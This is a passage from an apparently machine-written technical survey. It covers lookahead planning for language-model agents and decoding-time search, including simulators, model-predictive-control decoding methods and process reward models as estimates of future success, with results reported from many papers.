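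Predicting whether an action would work at all mattered most. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The larger models were wrong about only a quarter of these, but they mostly recognised failures they would have avoided anyway. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's predictions, which contained information Llama lacked.

Over whole tasks, by contrast, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate on 134 games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with the true next observations (88.8%). Yet when Qwen followed a prediction that the object it wanted would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly remind the agent of what it already knows. For example, a note about an empty shelf saves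 the agent from searching its long history to find out that it has already looked there.

Gemma succeeded 77.6% of the time when it took its first choice without rating any candidates. Rating candidates lowered its success to 70.9%, and adding its own predictions raised it to 76.9%, so the predictions only made up for most of that drop.

These findings raise doubts about how much of WebDreamer's gain came from foresight. Gu and colleagues found that rating candidates without simulation helped much less, but removing the simulation also removed the text about each candidate. Their test therefore can't show whether that text helped by predicting outcomes well or by reminding the model of useful information.

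A simulator trained on real outcomes can add information that the agent lacks. In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict the results of searches and page visits, and another to estimate how close an agent was to a correct answer. They used both to guide research agents without training the agents further. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, they compared three ways of scoring four candidate actions. Averaged over eight agent models, accuracy was 47.8% when the estimator was given only the action, 50.6% when it was also given a predicted result, and 53.9% when it was given the real result. The predictions therefore provided a little less than half the benefit of trying every action.

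The smallest agent answered 13.6% of the questions correctly by itself and 23.3% when the estimator chose among four actions. Adding predicted results raised accuracy to 29.1%, and increasing the number of candidates from four to 32 raised it to 41.7%. Much of the total gain came from the end value and the wider search.

More candidates can also hurt, because they give the estimator more chances to overrate a bad one. Across eight models and five sets of questions, using 32 candidates did worse than using some smaller number in 14 of 40 cases. Zhou and colleagues looked only one step ahead in these experiments. They warn that errors in simulated results can distort the estimator's rankings, because it learned from real ones.

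### Exact simulators and hidden moves

If prediction errors are what limit lookahead, an exact simulator should allow longer plans. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) supports this in one small environment. A planner that looked three steps ahead using verified code scored 7.5, the same as one that used the real environment. A simple agent without lookahead scored 5.0. Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0, but that score reflects formatting failures as well as wrong predictions, because the software could not read some of the model's replies and treated them as predictions that nothing would change.

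But even an exact simulator can fail to help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in a perfect copy of the environment before acting. The tasks included navigation, robot manipulation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Average success rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, stayed the same for one model and fell by four to eight points for the other six. Forcing the models to simulate before acting made results worse.

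The simulator made no errors here, so the loss came from how the models searched. The models were free to decide when to simulate, what to try and what to do with the result. Qian and colleagues found that they often used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives, or kept replanning without making progress. In Chen and Chen's experiments, ordinary software made the model rate every candidate and then chose the highest-rated one. With this procedure, true observations helped all three models. Agents may therefore benefit more from a simulator when a fixed procedure controls how they use it.

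Other people's actions are a further difficulty. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested an agent in Diplomacy, a board game where all players reveal their orders at once. A language model predicted the board after each of the agent's candidate moves. When its input included the other players' orders, the agent gained more territory as it compared more candidates. Without those orders, the same model gave the agent almost no benefit. The opponents followed a fixed program, so their orders weren't random, but the agent couldn't see them before choosing its own.

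## Predictive control applied to text generation

A language model that is only writing text can look ahead exactly and discard its drafts, which makes it well suited to model predictive control (MPC). Several research groups have therefore used ideas from MPC to improve a model's output during generation, without changing its weights. Their methods differ in how they define a segment, how far ahead they plan, whether they estimate the value of the state where a plan ends, and how much of each plan they keep in the output.

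### Trying out continuations before each step

A model normally picks its next action by how likely that action is, given the text so far. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong for an agent that must look at a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent finds a phone on a shelf and picks it up. It can carry only one object, so it is stuck when it later finds the bowl.

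The Predictive-Decoding method has the model try several continuations before each step. A step is an agent's action or a line of code.

1. The model writes K continuations, each covering the next step and up to six more.
2. The method scores each continuation by P, the probability that the model itself gives to it.
3. It draws one continuation at random, with chances proportional to exp(P/τ), where a small τ favours high scores more strongly.
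4. The agent carries out the first step of that continuation, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose one continuation starts with picking up the phone and has a probability of 0.2, while two others start with going to another shelf and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. With τ = 0.1, the agent picks up the phone 4% of the time. With τ = 1, it does so 29% of the time, close to the 33% it would if it chose among the three uniformly at random.

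The planning horizon is at most seven steps, the commitment length is one, and there is no end value. The probability of a continuation is the product of its steps' probabilities, so maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of −log p over the steps. That cost is never negative, so this is the kind of short-horizon problem that Grüne and Rantzer studied. But the method searches for probable text, so it produces correct answers only if the model assigns higher probability to correct work than to incorrect work.

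Ma and colleagues measured how often ordinary generation misses more probable text. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.30. If another opening has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9, that sequence has a probability of 0.36. A model that takes the likelier opening misses the more probable sequence, and they call the difference of 0.06 the myopic gap. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the gap exceeded 0.01 on 63% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model answered 65% of those problems correctly, compared with 82% of the rest. This doesn't show that myopia caused the errors, because problems that are easy for the model automatically count as non-myopic. If the model gives its answer a probability of at least 0.99, the gap can't exceed 0.01.

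### What the extra foresight added

Predictive-Decoding raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.3% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 29.7% to 34.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Beam search did about as well with three times the computation. A majority vote over eight independent answers reached 80.9% on GSM8K with little more than a third of the computation, but only 31.8% on MATH.

The agent tasks came from ALFWorld and from a set of planning puzzles called PDDL, with a limit of 20 steps.

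| Model and method | ALFWorld | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, acting directly | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning in writing before acting | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-3.5, Predictive-Decoding | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, acting directly | 19.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning in writing before acting | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Predictive-Decoding | 44.0% | 38.3% |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 60 in PDDL. If those sizes are right, the larger model completed 33 more tasks in ALFWorld than it did when acting directly, but only two more in PDDL. It used about 50 times as much computation.

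Longer plans helped more on some tasks than on others. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3 8B solved 44.3% without the method, 45.1% with one step of foresight and 57.3% with six. On GSM8K, one step gave 77.0%, and the other five added only 1.5 points.

For agents, the model also has to predict how the environment will respond, and it may be wrong, for example by predicting an apple in a fridge that has none. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 152 partial attempts at ALFWorld tasks and compared its ratings with human ones. The correlation was 0.13 when the prompt included only the steps so far, 0.29 when it also included the model's own predicted continuation, and 0.52 when the continuation came from the real environment instead.

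They also replaced the model's own probability with scores from Math-Shepherd, the process reward model, and accuracy on GSM8K rose to 87.9%. Most of this improvement came from the better scorer. Using Math-Shepherd only to pick the best of several finished answers gave 85.9% with a quarter of the computation.

### Rewriting the whole response

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, start from the standard short-horizon objective:

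$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} R(s_i,a_i)$$

The method adds up the rewards inside the plan and gives no value to the state where the plan ends. TD-MPC, one of the controllers it is modeled on, does value that state. According to *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026), TD-MPC learns a value function and uses it to score the end of each sampled plan. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this end value lets TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, keep its plans short. PETS, an earlier planner without an end value, has to extend its plans to reach distant rewards, and its prediction errors then compound.

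The omission matters less than the formula suggests, because Textual MPC doesn't work through the response one short plan at a time.

1. The model writes a complete response.
2. The method splits the response into segments and scores each one. Segments above a threshold become "subgoals" and go into a small buffer, where better segments replace worse ones once it is full.
3. The model writes three new complete responses, guided by subgoals from the buffer.
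4. After several rounds of scoring and rewriting, the method returns the highest-scoring complete response from any round.

Wang, Chen and colleagues call the subgoals "hindsight" subgoals because the method identifies them only after the model has written them. In one example, the model translates three sentences from a Chinese novel. The first and third translations score well and go into the buffer. The model then rewrites the whole passage. It keeps the first sentence and corrects the second, which had wrongly described a character as resisting rather than able to retreat safely.

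Every plan therefore extends to the end of the response, where no end value is needed. The model can reword any segment until the last round, even one already in the buffer. Because the method never commits to a short segment, its results can't show that short segments work without an end value. An agent could use the method to redraft a report or a program in a sandbox, but not to take back an email it has already sent.

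The translation tests used Llama 3.1 8B and an automatic quality score.

| Method | Chinese to English | Chinese to Russian | Chinese to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.36 | 86.28 | 88.97 |
| Token-level guidance (ARGS) | 63.99 | 43.03 | 51.97 |
| Best of 60 responses | 90.97 | 84.86 | 82.74 |
| Rewriting each sentence separately | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Textual MPC | 94.62 | 91.53 | 91.73 |

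Textual MPC beat the best of 60 in all three languages while generating far fewer responses. But for Russian and German, the best of 60 was worse than an ordinary single translation, so the reward model was selecting poor translations. For German, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language rose from 4.4% to 10.8%. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence for planning. Drafting the whole passage and then rewriting each sentence separately gave at least about three-quarters of the improvement over the unguided model in each language.

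On MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems, Textual MPC solved 61%, compared with 48% for a method that revises answers using written criticism. It also beat best-of-N with up to 35 attempts. A program counts as a subgoal if it passes at least one test. For example, on a task to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, the first program checked only whether the number was itself a square, but it passed one of three tests and so entered the buffer. The tests that guide the revisions appear to be the same ones that grade the final program, so the 61% measures how well the method repairs a program given its test results.

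The ablations changed one part of the method at a time and used long answers to users' questions. The average reward was 4.36 after one round and 4.60 after three. Doubling the buffer or the segment size lowered it by about 0.1, and a less accurate reward model lowered it to 4.33. The reward fell sharply when new segments replaced the oldest ones in the buffer instead of the worst, and it also fell when the buffer held only one segment. These tests support keeping good passages and building on them, but none shortened the horizon or added an end value.

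### A reward model for finished text as an end value

CARDS, the method introduced in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), commits to text one short segment at a time. A segment ends where the model's uncertainty about the next token becomes high, which often marks the start of a new thought, or after about 32 tokens. A reward model trained on complete responses then scores all the text so far. If the score reaches a threshold, CARDS keeps the segment permanently. If the score falls short by d, CARDS keeps the segment with probability exp(−d/β), which is 37% when d = β, and otherwise generates another.

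The horizon and the commitment length are both one segment. The reward model's score at the end of a segment serves as the end value. Li and colleagues argue that this score approximates the final reward expected if the unguided model finishes the response. Their evidence is that scores for unfinished responses correlate strongly with scores for the finished ones.

However, they also found that longer unfinished responses tend to score higher. A true expected reward can't rise like this on average over the unguided model's own responses, because the expected final reward before each sentence is already the average over all the sentences the model might write next. CARDS compensates by raising its threshold as the response grows, but this can't correct errors that differ between candidates.

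*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects generally to scoring partial text with reward models meant for whole responses, because the scores are noisy. The objection applies most directly to methods such as ARGS, which score the text after every token, often in the middle of a thought. CARDS avoids the most severe noise by choosing where to score.

CARDS took 76 minutes to write 100 responses with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 235 minutes for best-of-20. With a Mistral model of the same size, its responses earned an average reward of 12.49, compared with 7.61 for best-of-20. But GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the CARDS responses only slightly higher, at 7.65 compared with 7.45. Much of the extra reward may therefore come from exploiting errors in the reward model. The responses in the speed test were only 128 tokens long, so each contained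 few segments compared with an agent's trajectory.

### Training an estimate of the final reward

The alternative is to learn the end value directly. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the final reward that an unfinished response will earn if the unguided model completes it. One version learns from the rewards of finished responses. Another, CD-Q, uses a form of the Bellman equation in which the value of a text is the average value after the next token. At run time, the model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, and the method keeps the one with the highest predicted value and continues from there.

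This method is close to Bertsekas's rollout, but it uses a trained prediction instead of a simulation. If the scorer were exact, the method would therefore do at least as well on average as unguided writing.

Mudgal and colleagues first rewarded the model for longer responses. With six candidates per block, CD-Q matched best-of-50. The version trained on finished responses predicted length less accurately and did worse when choosing blocks. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, or summary quality, CD-Q improved the responses but didn't match best-of-K. On finished responses, the scorer agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it was trained to predict. The theory predicts this pattern, because a segment-by-segment method relies on its end value many times, while best-of-K judges finished text once.

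Smaller blocks also gave worse results, which fits the bound that grows with the number of choices. But part of this effect may come from how Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods. They compared improvements at equal distances from the unguided model's behaviour, and for block methods they used an upper limit on that distance:

$$\Big(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

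L is the length of the response. With K = 4 and L = 128, the limit is 2.5 for blocks of 32 tokens and 10.2 for blocks of eight. If the true distance is well below the limit, small blocks look worse than they are.

A trained scorer can also fail on new material. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports problems using Controlled Decoding with Llama 3 8B that persisted after the scorer's design was changed and its training data doubled. One suggested reason is that the model's responses to the training prompts differed too much from its responses to the test prompts.

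### Where the methods differ

| Method | Segment | Planning horizon | End value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | one token | one token | reward model for finished text | one token |
| CARDS | up to about 32 tokens | one segment | reward model for finished text | whole segment |
| Controlled Decoding, in blocks | up to 32 tokens | one block | trained estimate of the final reward | whole block |
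| Predictive-Decoding | one action or line of code | up to seven steps | none | one step |
| Textual MPC | a few sentences or a program | whole response | none needed | none until the last round |

None of these methods ranks short segments only by their own reward and then commits to them, which is the riskiest case in control theory. The methods that commit to each segment all estimate the value of what will follow. Predictive-Decoding has no such estimate, but it looks several steps ahead and replans after each step. These designs are consistent with control theory but don't test it, because no experiment removed only the estimate of future value.

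In the Chinese-to-English translation experiment, RE-Control, which trains a value function for unfinished text, scored 86.39, while ARGS scored 63.99 with the same reward model. But RE-Control adjusts the model's internal state instead of choosing tokens. GenARM, which trains a reward model specifically to score tokens, scored only 61.18. Value estimates may explain RE-Control's lead, but so may its gentler way of steering.

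*REAR* (2026) illustrates how an end value can be omitted unintentionally. REAR scores a response by comparing its probability with and without a statement of the user's preferences in the prompt. Its exact reward for each token also includes the value of the state before the token minus the discounted value of the state after it. Over a complete response, these terms cancel, as they did in the loss identity, so the probability comparison is enough. In an unfinished response, the value of the last state remains and can differ between candidates, so a search that ranks partial responses by the probability comparison alone leaves it out.

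All of these methods also depend on the model to write good candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods, and proposes using the reward model's gradients to choose a few tokens to insert, which steer the model towards better candidates. In the bound for an agent that considers only a few plans, this limitation appears as the shortfall δ, which no end value can reduce.

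Most of the experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may plan better without help. On GSM8K, Predictive-Decoding added 7.2 points for Llama 3 8B but 3.0 for the 70B version, which already solved 90.1% of the problems. But on MATH, the larger model gained slightly more. Apart from the two sets of agent tasks, the models wrote text or code without acting in an environment, so the methods never had to predict a tool's reply or recover from an action they couldn't undo.

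### Planning inside the model and in an environment

*Beyond Test-Time Memory* (2026) moves predictive control into the language model. One of the model's layers predicts the next token by solving a small planning problem over its own numerical state, with a reward for the plan's final state. The equations are simple enough to solve exactly, so the layer has no search error. But the quality of its plans still depends on how well this learned state represents what will happen in the task.

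*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in an environment. Like Textual MPC, it builds on model predictive path integral control, which samples many plans and gives more weight to those with better predicted results. Before acting, the agent uses a simulator to evaluate several candidate actions. The agent aims to complete the whole task within a fixed number of steps, so a simulation that stops earlier has to end with an estimate of the chance of success from that point.

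## Process reward models as estimates of future success

An agent that commits to one segment at a time needs an end value. A process reward model (PRM) looks like a ready-made one, because it already scores unfinished work, but its suitability depends on what the score estimates. Researchers use the name for models of at least four different quantities:

- Step correctness is whether the step just taken is right in itself.
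- The current-policy chance is the probability that the agent, behaving as it does now, will succeed from this point.
- The best-case chance is the probability of success if every later choice is the best possible.
- Progress is the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it.

Suppose an agent has two unfinished attempts to fix a program that crashes. In attempt A, it writes an accurate summary of the bug report, which uses some of its token budget. In attempt B, it writes a test that reproduces the bug but misspells a function name, which it will have to correct.

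| Quantity | Attempt A: summary | Attempt B: test | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | correct | incorrect | A |
| Current-policy chance | 0.55 (0.60 before) | 0.40 (0.20 before) | A |
| Best-case chance | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| Progress | −0.05 | +0.20 | B |

The two progress figures match an example in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). The other numbers are invented. In the paper's example, a beam search that ranks by the current policy's chance of success keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

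When success is the only reward, the best achievable chance of success from a state is V\*. The chance under the current policy can be lower, but choosing the steps that maximize it carries the rollout guarantee of doing at least as well as that policy. Step correctness doesn't measure a state's value. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer.

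A segment's progress is the change it makes in the current policy's chance of success. When an agent compares possible next segments from one state, ranking them by progress gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of success after each segment, because progress subtracts the same starting chance from each. The two rankings can differ only when the segments start from different states, as in a beam search.

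Published process reward models (PRMs) measure different things. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the current policy's chance of eventually succeeding from that step. *AgentPRM* (2025) combines that chance with progress. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses the name PRM for a model that grades only finished coding trajectories against a list of criteria, so it provides no end value for an unfinished one.

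### The best case and the likely case

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study a yes-or-no version of the best-case chance, which is whether a prefix can still be completed into a valid text. Suppose a model writes 20 random binary digits and only the string of 20 zeros is valid. If a verifier checks only finished strings, the model generates about 21 million digits on average before it produces the valid one. This falls to 40 digits if a perfect verifier checks the prefix after every digit and the model redraws each digit that fails.

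The same check can also give no useful guidance. If a string is valid when it contains at least one zero, every prefix passes until the last digit, because a zero can still be added. Ordinary reasoning is closer to this case, since a model can nearly always write that it made a mistake and start again. The best-case chance of success therefore stays close to 1 after both good and bad steps, which is little help to a model that rarely notices its mistakes. Control theory avoids this problem by assuming the planner can find the best continuation.

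The chance of success under the current policy can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here for a string of ten random binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is 1/16 whatever follows. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last five digits are also 0, and nothing otherwise. A random continuation therefore earns 1/16 after a 1, but an average of only 1/32 after a 0.

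A beam search that keeps up to 16 prefixes and ranks them by these exact averages soon drops every string that starts with 0. It ends with a reward of 1/16, although a reward of 1 was possible. This is still better than the average of 0.047 for writing at random, as the rollout guarantee implies.

### Measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur and colleagues score a step by the current policy's chance of success after it, plus a multiple of the step's progress. They measure progress as the change in the chance of success under a second policy, which they call the prover. The prover can't separate good steps from bad ones if it is so weak that it fails from almost every state, or so strong that it succeeds from almost every state. For example, a strong prover solves the problem equally well whether or not the model has just wasted a step restating the question.

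One way to adjust the prover's strength is to give the original model K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If one step leads to success 10% of the time and another 30%, the gap between them is 20 percentage points with one attempt, 42 with four attempts, and 3 with 32 attempts.

Setlur and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. For the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more from using the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than from using itself. With the same computation, beam search using the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than an outcome reward model choosing among finished answers. It also needed an eighth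 of the computation of a beam search that used only the current policy's chance of success.

### Small errors over a long text

Even a PRM that estimates the right quantity will make errors. Rohatgi and colleagues study how these errors build up when the goal is to sample texts in proportion to their reward rather than to find the single best text. If correct texts earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the target is the model's usual output with the incorrect texts removed.

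An exact current-policy value achieves this one token at a time. The method picks each token with a probability proportional to the model's own probability for it, multiplied by the value V of the resulting text. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with "a" or "b", and these lead to success 60% and 20% of the time. The method begins with "a" three times in four, which is also the share of correct texts that begin with "a". Over a whole text y, the intermediate values cancel:

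$$\prod_{h} \pi(y_h \mid y_{<h})\,\frac{V(y_{\le h})}{V(y_{<h})} \;=\; \pi(y)\,\frac{r(y)}{V(\varnothing)}$$

Here π is the model's probability, r(y) is the reward of the finished text, and V(∅) is the average reward before the model has written anything.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate approximate values with texts in which each token is "a", "b" or "c" with equal probability. A text is valid if it contains no "c", so the target distribution uses "a" and "b" equally often. If the scorer overrates every text that ends in "a" by 5%, the method picks "a" with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51.2%.

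Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In this example, it is about 0.10 for texts of 100 tokens, 0.30 for 1,000 and 0.78 for 10,000. The 10,000-token texts contain about 5,122 a's on average instead of 5,000, while random variation typically changes the count by only about 50 either way.

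All these texts are still valid, because the scorer gives 0 to any text that contains a c. The error changes which valid texts appear, but not the success rate.

A scorer that lags by one step reduces the reward. In the paper's second example, the model writes random binary digits and the reward is the share of 1s. The target distribution favours texts with more 1s and has an average reward of 0.73. The lagging scorer returns the value from before the latest digit, so it gives a new 0 the same score as a new 1. The method then picks digits at random and averages 0.50, even though no score is wrong by more than a factor of two. An agent's PRM could lag in the same way if a bad edit becomes visible only when the tests run in the next segment.

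### Errors that don't accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues found an exception for self-consistent scorers, meaning those whose score for each text equals the average score after one more token. Such a scorer is the exact value function for a slightly different reward. If its scores are within 5% of the true values, the probability of each finished text is wrong by at most a factor of 1.05², or about 10%. The total variation distance then stays below 0.05 at every length. The scorer that overrates "a" isn't self-consistent, because its 5% bonus disappears once another token follows.

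A scorer trained to predict the results of sample continuations is not necessarily self-consistent. One way to ensure consistency is to calculate each step's score from two language models, dividing the probability that a trained model assigns to the step by the probability that the original model assigns to it. In the cancelling formula, this ratio is the factor by which the step changes V, so it measures progress. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives step scores for agents by similarly comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning with its reference model. However, Rohatgi and colleagues note that such implicit values may be harder to learn.

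These results bound the error relative to the true value, whereas the loss bound in ε bounds the absolute error. The distinction matters when the current policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy picks 40 binary digits at random and only one string is correct. Even after 20 correct digits, its chance of success is less than one in a million. A scorer that returns 0 for every prefix up to that point is therefore never off by more than one in a million, but it provides no guidance.

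### Correcting errors by deleting text

Botta and colleagues let the model backtrack, because a method that only adds text can't use a later score to revise an earlier choice. When a trained verifier rejects a prefix, their method deletes the last few tokens and replaces them with the model's most likely tokens. The user sets how many tokens to delete and how many times to backtrack.

VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, instead chooses randomly at each step whether to add a token or delete the last one. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for it multiplied by the score of the longer text. The weight for deleting is the score of the current text. Suppose the current text scores 0.6, but its continuations average only 0.3, weighted by the model's probabilities. VGB then deletes the last token with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two-thirds, so it tends to delete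 tokens from texts whose scores were too high.

If the scores of finished texts are exact and the scores of unfinished texts are within a constant factor of the truth, VGB can get as close to the target distribution as the user wants. This guarantee covers both the 5% bonus and the one-step delay. Without exact final scores, the guarantee is only that most good texts won't be much rarer in VGB's output than in the target distribution.

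With exact values, VGB is as likely to delete a token as to add one, so it moves back and forth, and the number of steps in a run grows with the square of the text's length. A run may also stop in the middle of a text and have to start again, which raises the total to the cube of the length, though a refinement brings it back to the square. Ignoring constant factors, the square is 100 million steps for a text of 10,000 tokens and 400 for an agent's trajectory of 20 segments.

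In small experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters write test cases for a Python function, then compared the results with the target distribution. The error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 without backtracking, but the two methods did about equally well on object types.

An agent can backtrack in this way only through steps that it can undo.

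### Tree search compared with finished answers

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether a PRM is accurate enough to guide a search. They used 23 sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its accompanying PRM. They treated the PRM's score as an estimate of the best-case chance of success.

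| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 finished answers, by final PRM score | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.8–71.9% |
| Best of 6 next steps, one step at a time | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 next steps, one step at a time | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1% |

No tree search method did better than choosing the best of eight finished answers. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated considerably more text. Raising the number of candidates at each step from six to 20 did not help.

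Greedy best-first search may have done so badly because it always extends the highest-scoring prefix found so far, which means comparing prefixes of different lengths. Monte Carlo tree search ranked best among the tree searches across the problem sets. Much like rollout, it uses the PRM to score only completed solutions.

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's scores predicted correct answers. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM estimates the value of early steps poorly.

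However, the correlation would also fall for a PRM that perfectly estimated the current policy's chance of success, because the outcome is still undecided early in a solution. If half of all attempts succeed and the true chances are 0.1 or 0.9, a perfect score has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. If the true chances are 0.4 or 0.6, the correlation is only 0.2. The falling correlation is therefore less direct evidence against the PRM than the failure of step-by-step selection to improve on finished answers.

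A PRM's scores predict the final outcome least well early in a task, which is a problem for short-horizon planning. At that stage, almost all the reward lies beyond the end of the plan, so the choice of plan depends almost entirely on the end value, the estimate of the reward still to come when the plan stops. Near the end of a task, a plan can reach the final outcome and needs no end value.

Within about 30 steps of the end, the PRM's scores predicted correctness better on the two problem sets it had trained on than on the others. Further from the end, the correlation was similarly low for both groups.

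### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

More search can make a PRM's errors more harmful. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models each score as the true value plus a limited bias and random noise. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prefixes tends to favour overrated ones, as it would with any estimate of end value.

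Suppose one candidate can still lead to a correct answer and the others are dead ends. The good candidate's true value is higher by two standard deviations of the noise, and the estimates are unbiased. The search then picks a dead end 8% of the time when there is one, 18% when there are three, and 41% when there are 15. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also adds dead ends.

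The risk grows with the length of the task, because the search can lose its last good prefix at any step. Keeping several prefixes lowers the risk, because the search then drops a good prefix only if several dead ends score higher.

This argument assumes that a dead end is permanent. That assumption fits an agent that has deleted a file better than a model that has made an algebra mistake, because models can often correct their mistakes in written mathematics. Joo and Klabjan also assume that scores are noisier early in a solution, citing Cinquin and colleagues in support.

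Their remedy, maximin search, keeps prefixes that have high scores but differ from one another. It assumes that similar prefixes share similar scoring errors, so a group of near-copies could all be overrated together. To choose m prefixes, it maximises

$$\sum_{i} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where both sums run over the chosen prefixes, sᵢ is a prefix's score, Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of two prefixes from 0 to 1, and B sets the strength of the penalty. With B = 0.3, two identical prefixes that score 0.9 each are worth 1.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.20. Two completely different prefixes that score 0.9 and 0.8 are worth 1.7 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps those instead.

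Joo and Klabjan tested two small language models on four sets of mathematics problems, with 16 or 64 candidates. Maximin search had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in 14 of the 16 comparisons. They report an average relative improvement of 17 to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but in percentage points the change ranged from −0.2 to +7.8 and averaged 2.1. The largest gain was on a set of only 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, one model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.2% in the better of its two comparisons.

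Ordinary PRM-guided beam search scored 0.6 points lower on average than choosing the best finished answer, consistent with Cinquin and colleagues' results. Maximin search scored 1.4 points higher on average than choosing the best finished answer. The scores of unfinished solutions therefore contained some useful information that ordinary beam search did not exploit.

In a further test on 100 problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Ordinary search lost 12.7% of its original accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%.

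### Scoring unfinished agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes PRMs for agents as largely unexplored, partly because the usual way to estimate the current policy's chance of success doesn't work after an irreversible action. That method requires continuing from the same state many times and counting the successes.

Even when an agent can return to a state, the estimates are rough. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.26 percentage points, the error allowed by the loss bound in the 20-segment example, would take about 37,000 continuations from a single state. A trained PRM needs fewer per state because it can learn from similar states. Setlur and colleagues found that it was better to sample many different prefixes when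 the budget was small, and to sample each prefix more often when it was larger.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) introduces CER, a method that predicts whether an unfinished attempt at a coding task will succeed, and measures how the scores change during one attempt at each of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the outcomes being predicted were the same. The cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.755 to 3.514. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, always predicting 50% would give a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the scores were slightly worse than that at step 10 and far worse by step 100.

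CER can still help an agent choose between attempts of the same length, as its designers intended. It becomes a problem when a search compares a short attempt with a long one, or when an agent uses the score to decide whether its last ten steps made progress.

Early predictions may be difficult for any method. *Before the Rollout Ends* also tests a simple signal that requires knowing the correct repair. It measures what share of the files changed in that repair the agent has touched so far. Even this signal predicted success only weakly, and only after step 20.

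## Segment rewards in the training of agents

Training an agent on segment rewards may or may not make it myopic, depending on whether the training algorithm credits each segment with all the rewards that follow it or only with its own.

### Two credit rules

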